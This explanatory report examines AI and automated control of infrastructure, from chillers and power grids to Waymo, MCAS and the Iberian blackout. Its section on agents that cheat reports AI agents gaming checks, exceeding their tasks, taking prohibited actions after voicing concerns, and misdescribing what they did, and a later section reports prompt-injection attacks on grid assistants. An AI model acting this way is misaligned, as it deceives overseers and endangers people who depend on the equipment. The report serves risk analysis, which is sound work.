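Water treatment is harder to control than pumping because the effects of a change take longer to appear. Wastewater plants blow air through tanks to give oxygen to the bacteria that break down waste. If a controller reduces the air to save electricity, the outgoing water may not visibly change for hours, and by then the plant may have released some poorly treated water. Software that predicted only 15 minutes ahead, as BCOOLER did, would miss the problem.

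On power grids, researchers have concentrated on topology control, the kind of substation switching that TenneT's GridOptions tool recommends. A substation with 10 connections, such as lines, that can each attach to either of two conductors has 2⁹, or 512, distinct arrangements. Nine such substations together have 512⁹, or about 2 × 10²⁴. The number of arrangements is a good reason to use AI for the search, but whether AI should also operate the switches is a separate question.

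So far, AI mostly operates simulated power grids. The benchmark *RL2Grid* (2025) and the competitions that Marot and colleagues drew on both use simulations, and TenneT's operators still do the switching themselves on the real Dutch grid. The caution is understandable because a wrong switch immediately changes power flows across the network, and a grid operator can't alternate between two controllers on different days as easily as a building manager can.

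Driverless trains have much more authority and mostly don't use learning to exercise it. Metros in Lille and Vancouver have run without drivers since the 1980s. Their computers follow engineers' rules about where each train is and how fast it can safely go. For a train that brakes at a steady rate *a*, the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance *d* is

*v* = √(2*ad*).

A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and has 200 metres of clear track ahead can travel at up to 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, and still stop in time. Real systems add margins for delays and slippery rails, but an engineer can still check every step of the calculation.

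Fences, tunnels and platform doors keep most obstacles away from these trains. On open track, a driverless train may have to recognise a person or a fallen tree, and developers use image recognition based on machine learning for that. Elsewhere on the railway, machine learning mostly supports people's decisions. Examples are the New York phones used to detect track defects by sound and the hints that speed up DB InfraGO's dispatching software.

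### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has given learned software far more freedom than any of the industrial plants have. Its robotaxis choose their own route, lane and speed with nobody at the wheel. Regulators set part of their operating envelope by deciding where they may drive. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area in the north and south of the state (CPUC, 2026).

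Waymo's safety record is good. The company analysed more than 270 million miles of driving in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026 and found 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. That implies about 1,026 such crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or roughly 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

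An independent study found a similar but smaller effect. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 68 per cent figure may not conflict with the 82 per cent one, because the study also counted crashes without injuries.

Waymo's safety data page compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, so it doesn't settle how safe the cars are on freeways, where the trouble occurred. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company began running driverless cars on California freeways only in November 2025.

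In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, attributes this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

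The update did not solve the problem. Eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes between the start of October and late November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo restricted its cars' operating conditions to keep them away from closures. In another incident that month, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

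California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other US markets but kept operating on city streets. On 19 November it filed a recall of about 4,500 vehicles over the closed freeway lanes, though it was still working on the fix. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and the cars hit nothing, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

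Software updates have left other problems unresolved. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. In May 2026 the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets.

Waymo's cars can have a low average crash rate and still repeat a dangerous error at construction closures, because closures are a tiny share of the miles driven. A human driver might also enter a closed lane, and Waymo's critics rarely give a rate for that. But construction workers depend on drivers recognising the cones, and seven cars with the same software made the same mistake on one day.

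The closures also show a weakness in using an operating envelope to limit an AI's authority. A simple device can check a chiller's limit against a thermometer, but the edge of a Waymo car's envelope may be a row of cones that workers put out an hour ago. Unless Waymo learns of the closure in advance, the car has to recognise that edge with the same software that the limit is meant to guard against.

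### What control saves

Space cooling uses about a tenth of the world's electricity, according to figures that Luo and colleagues cite. If AI cut that use by 10 per cent everywhere, world electricity use would fall by about 1 per cent. The real saving would be lower, because many air conditioners are small units with little for the software to coordinate.

The plants' reported savings range from 9 per cent of a chiller plant's energy to 40 per cent of the steam used to hold the level in one column. The smallest figures come from the trials with the most careful comparisons. A utility planning a similar project can more reasonably expect savings near 10 per cent than near 40, unless its existing control is manual or poor.

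A building's energy savings can be worth more to the whole grid than to the building itself. RAND, a US research organisation, modelled a very cold week in Europe, when heating strained the electricity supply. In the model, AI that automatically adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and reduced average costs by around 10 per cent. AI that moved electricity use to cheaper hours hardly affected prices, but it increased reserves and smoothed sharp changes in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

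A small cut in demand may have been enough to double the reserves. A grid that can supply 100 gigawatts and faces demand of 96 has 4 gigawatts in reserve. Cutting demand by 5 per cent saves 4.8 gigawatts and raises the reserve to 8.8, more than double. On a mild day with demand of 60 gigawatts, the same percentage cut would raise the reserve from 40 to 43. RAND's result is therefore a good argument for automatic load reduction during a cold spell, but it doesn't show what the technology would save over a year.

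RAND also ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators. Performance began to decline as more operators adopted AI, because operators without it struggled to respond to unexpected actions by those with it. Measuring the benefit to one operator may therefore overstate the benefit to the whole grid.

### The cases compared

The table applies the six questions to the systems that have controlled real equipment. It includes the driverless metro for comparison, because the metro has wide authority and no need for learning. The controller at Yokkaichi has run for years but moves only two valves. Waymo has had the most trouble keeping its software within the intended limits. It also has the widest range of actions and the fewest limits that a simple device could check, but there are too few cases to tell which of the two matters more.

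| System | What it changes | How far | How fast | Before anyone looks | Undoing a change | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne pump optimiser | Which of six pumps run, and their speeds | Values the PLC accepts, for a flow that operators set | When the flow, reservoir level or available pumps change | The PLC checks that the software is still running | Pump speeds are easy to restore | The PLC, automatically |
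| Google data-centre cooling (2018) | Settings of cooling equipment | Within operators' limits and the site's own | Every 5 minutes | Automatic monitoring is continuous | Control passes smoothly back to conventional rules | Operators at any time; automatic checks |
| BCOOLER in two buildings | 12 settings, including chiller temperatures and pump numbers | Fixed ranges, such as 40–52°F for a chiller | Every 5 minutes | Automatic checks; the conventional program takes over on alternate days | Minutes for most settings, up to two hours for a chiller | Trane, the AI team and automatic checks |
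| ENEOS Materials distillation column | Two valves | Rule-based limits, with a liquid level within 5% of target | Operators used to act about every 15 minutes | Plant alarms stay on; one run lasted 35 days without a takeover | Valves can move back, but spoiled product stays spoiled | Operators; automatic shutdowns |
| Driverless metro, without learning | Speed, braking and doors | Up to a speed from which the train can stop in time | Fractions of a second | Control-room staff supervise the line | Speed is easy to change; a collision is permanent | Control-room staff; automatic train protection |
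| Waymo robotaxi | Route, lane and speed | Approved areas and types of road | Fractions of a second | Remote staff help in unclear situations | A wrong turn is easy to correct; a collision is permanent | Waymo and its regulators |

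## How AI with control authority fails

Unlike a model that only forecasts failures, an AI controller acts on its own errors. If it misjudges a pump's condition, it changes the pump's speed, and that change affects the next readings it receives. The error may then shrink, persist or grow, depending on how quickly and strongly the controller reacts.

### How a delay makes errors grow

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a small tank at a set level. Every minute it measures the error, the gap between the actual level and the set point, and moves the level by 1.5 times that much in the opposite direction. It overcorrects, perhaps because its training simulator understated the power of the pumps. If *e*ₜ is the error at minute *t*, then

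*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − 1.5*e*ₜ = −0.5*e*ₜ.

Each error is half the size of the last and has the opposite sign, so the level soon settles. If the readings arrive one minute late, the controller subtracts 1.5 times the previous minute's error instead:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − 1.5*e*ₜ₋₁.

The table shows what happens after a disturbance raises the level by 1 centimetre.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
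| Error with fresh readings (cm) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Error with readings one minute old (cm) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.6 |

At minute 2 in the second row, the water is half a centimetre too low. The controller is still using the reading from minute 1, when the water was too high, so it lowers the level by another 1.5 centimetres. The swings grow by an average of about 22 per cent a minute (a factor of √1.5) until the tank overflows or the pumps reach their limits.

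A controller that made smaller corrections would avoid this. With up-to-date readings, the error dies out as long as each correction is less than twice the error. With a delay of one minute, each correction must be less than the error itself.

A forecaster with the same delay would only report the level one minute late. Every reading in the example was accurate when the sensor took it, so testing the sensor would reveal no fault.

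### MCAS and the faulty sensor

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX was conventional software, with no machine learning. When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*.

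The FAA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX (2020) describes how a wrong reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS and lead to a loss of control. If the pilot countered with the electric trim switch and then released it, MCAS reset and, if the reading was still high, pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands added up until the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the control surface that raises and lowers the nose.

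So MCAS had a limit on each action but none on the total, like the valve that could drift 24 points between hourly checks.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in Indonesia, that sensor was a replacement that a workshop had miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Indonesian investigators said MCAS depended too heavily on a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

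Boeing's corrections addressed each of these faults. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once per event and stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable stabiliser failure, safety not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Software was only part of the problem. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blame Boeing's lack of transparency and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight".

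Learning could make a controller less dependent on any one sensor. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a group of neural networks trained with some sensor readings randomly hidden. When a sensor fails, the networks that don't use it still produce sensible actions, and the others adjust towards the group's combined answer. In simulation, these groups recovered from failed sensors, while groups that always received every reading did not. But the networks adjust at every step during use, so the controller running next month will differ slightly from the one engineers tested.

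### Conditions outside the training data

A learned controller may behave well in conditions like those in its training data and badly elsewhere. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained a controller on a small simulated grid. In normal conditions, it kept the grid running for an average of 164 steps out of 200. When Malik forced a line out of service, the average fell below 50 steps. The experiment had only 30 normal runs and 20 with an outage.

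Learned controllers can sometimes handle unfamiliar conditions. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026), one stabilised a simulated grid after a fault that was absent from its training. A centralised controller with a fixed formula also stabilised the grid, but it took about 58 seconds and used far more power.

The structure of a model can also limit the effect of a wrong estimate. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home heating controller whose internal estimate of solar heating became negative, as if sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy and did not behave erratically, because its developers had built the basic physics of heat flow into the model.

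Poor information can further weaken a controller's performance in unfamiliar conditions. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tests a fixed controller with corrected and uncorrected estimates of electricity demand. Without the corrections, the controller scored about 90 points lower when demand varied normally and 206 points lower when it varied more strongly. In the harder test, 90 per cent of runs still reached the end without corrections, compared with 96 per cent with them.

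A simulator can also differ from the real plant. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report on a learned controller that switched two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store in a research factory's heating network. They compared it with the factory's fixed rules over 90 simulated days and three real ones.

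| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The learned controller was 18 per cent cheaper than rule-based control in simulation, but slightly more expensive in the factory, where it also let the water supply fall further below the target temperature. The factory trial lasted only three days, and its two runs started from different conditions. Still, the engineers had calibrated the simulator with factory data, and its gas and electricity totals were within 5 or 6 per cent of the measured ones.

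Such errors can do more harm in a controller than in a forecaster, because a controller searches for the action with the best predicted result and so tends to choose one that the simulator overestimates. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the simulator's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The highest estimate will be almost 8 per cent too high on average.

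More accurate simulators reduce the problem. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a controller trained on an accurate model worked in the laboratory without adjustment. Another, trained on a rough approximation, seemed successful in simulation but was brittle on the real equipment. A controller can also perform poorly if its simulator leaves out signal noise and delays.

### Rewards that leave something out

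A controller can also do what its reward encourages and still harm the plant. Suppose engineers reward a pump controller for saving electricity but leave out the wear from starting the motor. If each extra stop and start saves $5 of power and causes $8 of wear, a controller that does this 20 times a day will appear to save $100 a day while costing the utility a net $60. More training would make it better at finding these false savings.

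Adding wear to the reward requires deciding how heavily to weight it. Lademann and colleagues describe a reward for the research factory that combined monetary costs with penalties for cold water and frequent starts, which have no obvious price. In simulation, the learned controller ran the heat and power units for an average of 4.4 hours at a time, compared with 15.6 hours under the fixed rules. The average was still above the manufacturer's three-hour minimum, but the shorter runs meant many more starts.

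The controller also left one unit idle and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, which made little use of cheap electricity. The researchers attribute this mainly to the weights in the reward, the lack of forecasts and a setting that made future savings count for less.

Simpler rewards avoid some of these choices. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted the search method of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, to a simulated grid. They found that an effective controller needed an all-or-nothing reward, a few rules based on grid expertise and only the line loads as input. An all-or-nothing reward needs no weights, but it gives cheap and expensive ways of keeping the grid running the same score.

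### Agents that cheat or exceed their task

AI agents that use language models can repeat bad behavior learned in their original training. Developers often reward a model for passing a check, such as a software test, and the model can learn to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published cheating rates for many models in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, and two Anthropic models cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that had 20 chances to cheat each day and took 0.8 per cent of them would cheat about once a week.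 The scenarios were designed to measure cheating, though, so they don't show how often such chances arise in a control room.

Suppose a utility lets the leak agent from the earlier example change alarm settings and close valves, and asks it to resolve a night-time leak alarm. It could cheat by raising the alarm's threshold, which stops the alarm but not the leak. Or it could exceed its task by closing a main valve, which stops the leak but also cuts off a hospital's water.

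The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both going outside a task's scope and breaking explicit rules as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated and, when asked afterwards, described this as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. A utility therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did, or assume that an agent that recognises a rule will follow it.

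Logs are more reliable. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation group METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. When an agent controls equipment, however, monitoring has to work before the action takes effect, because reading the log the next morning won't restore the hospital's water.

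### Manipulated inputs

An attacker may also feed a controller false data about the plant. Koelemij (2026), drawing on more than 45 years in process automation, explains in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that the controller's decisions can then be logical and still be wrong for the real equipment. The attacker might cause a series of small changes, each plausible by itself, that gradually reduce the plant's safety margin without stopping anything.

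Conventional controllers also depend on their data, but Koelemij argues that AI adds to the problem because it may interpret more kinds of information and make decisions in ways that are harder to inspect.

Language models can also mistake text they are reading for instructions. When Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material for models to process, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against the most resistant model and 94.3 per cent against the least resistant, iAfrica reports. Choosing a more resistant model helps, but even 2.3 per cent is high for software that can operate a breaker.

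*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on an AI assistant for grid operators. Someone tampers with a document or update that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A hurried operator accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. If the assistant could switch lines itself, the attacker would not need an operator to accept the recommendation.

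### One fault at a hundred sites

An attack or hidden error that affects one copy of a model may affect every other copy too. This is a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because they share a fault.

In one hypothetical group of 100 pumping stations, the controllers have independent faults, and each station has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. In a second group of the same size, all the stations share a model that fails everywhere at once, on average once a century.

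| | Independent faults | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average station failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures in a year | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |

When faults are independent, a town that loses its pumps can usually borrow crews and water tankers from its neighbours, but no town has any to lend if they all lose their pumps on the same morning. If the harm in a year grows with the square of the number of failed stations, two failures do four times as much harm as one. The shared model would then do about 50 times as much harm on average as independent faults, even though the failure rates are equal.

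The shared model would probably look safer until it failed. Over 30 years, the independent controllers would produce about 30 failures for engineers to study. The shared model would have a 74 per cent chance of not failing at all in that time, and the utilities might then cancel their other precautions.

Engineers who find a fault in a shared model at one site can correct it at all 100, and a supplier with many customers can afford more testing. If these advantages made the shared model fail only once in 10,000 years, it could be the better choice even with the heavier weight on large failures. But a century without a failure would be weak evidence that the rate is that low.

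Thapa and colleagues point out that otherwise independent operators can depend on the same training data, model, cloud provider or source of updates. They offer a framework and do not count the failures these shared dependencies cause. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes on one day are a more concrete example.

### RAND's model of a shared grid

Controllers can also cause trouble together without sharing a fault, because each one changes the conditions for the others. At RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* by adapting an existing mathematical game about a power grid.

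The game has two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, choose how much to use. Each player's payoff is roughly

own benefit or cost − λ × |demand − supply|,

where λ is large enough to make every player care about keeping supply and demand in balance. The researchers measured the grid's performance by adding up the players' benefits, then subtracting the generators' costs and the penalty for any imbalance.

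At each step, the program picks one player at random to reconsider its choice, unless a simulated network fault has cut that player off. The player selects an action with a probability proportional to e^(*T* × payoff), where *T* controls how strongly the player favours actions with higher payoffs. If *T* is 1 and one action's payoff is 5 points higher than another's, the player is about 148 times as likely to choose it, so poor choices are rare but still possible.

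The researchers gave some players an AI advantage and tested four kinds separately:

- considering every possible action, while players without AI could consider only actions close to their current one
- getting more frequent turns
- being half as likely to lose their connection
- being more likely to choose the action with the best payoff

For each advantage, they varied the number of AI players from one generator and one aggregator up to 12 of each. They ran every combination 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time.

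Only the wider choice of actions did harm. With one or three AI players of each kind, the grid's score rose to around −15,000, close to the best possible score of about zero. The trouble seems to have begun at about six of each kind, though the paper is inconsistent on this. With that many or more, the grid improved faster at first, but more and more runs later fell towards a stable score of about −4.5 million. None of the researchers' runs of the original game recovered after reaching that level.

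A player with the full range of actions occasionally made a very bad choice, such as a large, unnecessary change in output. The next player might be unable to correct it, or might make another mistake. Players without AI also made poor choices, but these were small enough for others to correct, so those players acted as a buffer. When the researchers restricted every player to nearby actions, the grid was stable but settled at about −970,000, much worse than with a few unrestricted players.

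The "AI" players in this part of the experiment differed from the others only in having a wider choice of actions, and they were no better at avoiding bad ones. Every player in the original game has that freedom, and its runs sometimes collapsed in the same way with no players labelled as AI. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of giving a controller wide authority than about machine learning. It does not show whether a real AI system with that authority would make fewer bad choices.

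Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the findings of the original game. They tested only one algorithm and suspect that others might do better. They also used only one model of a grid, which does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures. RAND had not formally edited their working paper. They recommend limiting the actions AI can take, keeping human oversight, or using AI in less critical positions, and they call for more research.

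### The Iberian blackout

Many separate automatic actions can collapse a real grid without any AI. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that does not include AI.

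The central problem was high voltage. Alternating current involves reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power helps hold the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when they produced less, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

Automatic protection then began disconnecting plants to guard them against the high voltage. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

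| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |

Whether such a chain stops or spreads depends on how much each disconnection raises the voltage. Suppose three plants disconnect at 436, 437 and 438 kilovolts, and each disconnection adds 2 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 436, the first plant disconnects and raises it to 438, so the other two disconnect as well. If each disconnection added only half a kilovolt, the voltage would stop at 436.5 and two plants would keep running.

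Some of the plants could have followed their rules exactly and still contributed to the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Spanish rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts in some circumstances, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. That left a margin of 5 kilovolts at most. Other plants had badly set protection that did not follow the rules. According to pv magazine, a significant number disconnected below the voltages specified for their connection points, and Power Magazine reports that some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

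The grid's emergency system worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it disconnects customers when generation falls short and the blackout began with excess voltage. Disconnecting customers also failed to prevent a collapse in part of the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, though the cause was different. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how the loss of one overloaded line led to the loss of an area's two remaining connections, which left the area with too little generation of its own.

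In Spain, people were too slow to intervene. The grid had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically. The blackout therefore supports checking how automatic devices behave together rather than replacing them with people, because each plant's protection responded to local conditions while its disconnection affected the whole grid. A learned controller with a reward based only on its own site could also fail to account for its effect on the rest of the grid.

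### Which failures come from learning

| Failure | Conventional automation | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Overcorrecting on late readings | Yes, but engineers can often calculate the safe limit | Yes, and engineers may have to find the limit by testing |
| Acting on a faulty sensor | Yes, as with MCAS | Yes, though some training methods help |
| Meeting unexpected conditions | Yes, but the written rules show what the device will do | Yes, and the response is harder to predict |
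| Exploiting a gap in the reward | No, though engineers can choose a bad set point | Yes |
| Cheating or exceeding a task | No | Yes, in AI agents |
| Obeying instructions hidden in text | No | Yes, in language models |
| Failing at many sites together | Yes, through shared settings or software | Yes, also through shared models and training data |
| Adding up to a collapse | Yes, as in Spain | Yes, in principle |

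MCAS and the Iberian blackout are evidence about giving authority to automatic systems, but it would be misleading to use them as evidence against machine learning. Decades of reliable relays and autopilots are equally weak evidence in its favour. A relay has one threshold to test, whereas BCOOLER uses 50 measurements. Even if each measurement had only ten possible values, there would be 10⁵⁰ combinations, far too many to test one by one.

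Koelemij argues that risk comes from an AI system's authority, not its capability, although he accepts that bad advice can also lead to harm. MCAS is evidence for his argument, since the same faulty sensor would have been much less dangerous if it had only fed a display. But the alarm software that failed at FirstEnergy in 2003 had no authority over the grid, and its failure still contributed to a blackout. Risk could also differ between two AI agents with identical permission to operate a valve. In Gray Swan's tests, the share of cases in which an agent cheated ranged from less than 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent, depending on the agent.

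## Handing control back to people

Operators of automated equipment usually plan for a person to take over if the controller fails. Whether that works depends on the person's skill and how much time they have. They have far more time if the equipment can simply stop.

### Where stopping is safe

A train can usually reach a safe state by stopping, and a pump by switching off while the town draws on its storage tank. Both states are temporary, because the passengers will eventually have to get out and the tank will run dry, but they give people time to think.

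An aircraft cannot safely stop in midair, so a person or an automated system has to keep flying it until it lands. Grid operators can disconnect a line or a district, but switching off the whole grid would cause the blackout they are trying to prevent.

| System | Safe state | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Stopped on a clear section of track | A train at 72 km/h can brake to a stop in 20 seconds without a driver's help |
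| Pump filling a town's tank | Off, until the tank runs low | Often hours |
| Car on a freeway | Stopped clear of traffic | Seconds |
| Aircraft in cruise | On the ground | Less than a minute to prevent loss of control on Air France 447 |
| Power grid | None for the grid as a whole | 24 seconds in Spain in 2025, from the first large disconnection to the loss of the lines to France |
| UK flight-planning system | Fewer flights | About two hours before staff have to restrict traffic |

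Suppose the same controller fails ten times a year at each of two sites, and operators at both take over successfully 95 per cent of the time. The first site has no safe state, so it has an accident every two years on average. The second has an automatic trip that safely shuts it down in 99 per cent of the cases the operators miss, so it has a shutdown roughly every two years and an accident about every 200 years. Accidents are therefore 100 times as frequent at the first site, even though the software and the operators are equally good at both.

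### How long a takeover takes

To take over, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Suppose the reservoir gauge at Sugarloaf sticks, and the pump optimiser keeps choosing pumps for the wrong water level. An operator might take 5 minutes to notice the high power use, 10 to trace it to the gauge, 2 to choose the station's normal automatic control and 1 to switch over. Those 18 minutes would only waste some electricity at the pumping station, but they would be 45 times too long on a grid collapsing as fast as Spain's.

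Most of the detailed measurements come from driving experiments. EE World describes one by Eriksson and Stanton, in which 26 people took back control of a simulated car travelling at 70 miles per hour. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, enough time for the car to travel about 60 to 800 metres. People doing another task took longer. However, road conditions were normal, so the drivers had little reason to hurry.

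*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which combined 129 studies, found that drivers take back control faster when the situation is urgent, when a sound or vibration alerts them, and when they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 65 per cent reduction in takeover time and head-up displays with a 15 per cent reduction.

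Real takeovers could still be slower. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that participants know they are in an experiment, and that averages don't show the slowest people, who are the most likely to crash. If one takeover in 100 came too late, a fleet with 1,000 takeovers a day would have 10 late ones, even if its average takeover time was short. The 129 studies also measured how quickly people took over, not how well, and a driver can grab the wheel within two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane.

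There is less evidence for trains. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) adds 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles, which give regulators a human baseline for driverless trains. Taking over from a failed controller would probably take longer than reacting to an obstacle, because working out why the controller failed is harder.

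### Bainbridge's argument

The person who takes over may also be out of practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make an operator's job harder, because designers leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks include handling abnormal conditions, which takes more skill than usual.

Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An unpractised operator tends to overcorrect, so the process swings around its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections. Knowledge of the plant fades too. Former manual operators can supervise for years on their old skills, which may hide the problem until people without that experience replace them.

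Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Asking people to watch the automation all day doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

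A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. It might run a worn pump slightly faster each week and keep the flow on target until the motor reaches its limit. The operator would then take over a station with no spare capacity, having had no earlier sign of trouble.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. Suppose two stations have five operators each. The first station's controller fails 50 times a year, so each operator takes over about 10 times a year. The second's fails once every two years, so each operator takes over about once a decade. If the practised operators fail in 1 per cent of takeovers and the unpractised ones in 50 per cent, the first station has an accident every two years and the second every four. The better controller still halves the number of accidents, but it is 100 times as reliable.

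*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies to examine three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems Bainbridge described remained.

### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 is a useful test of Bainbridge's argument, although the aircraft's automation was conventional. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings disagreed.

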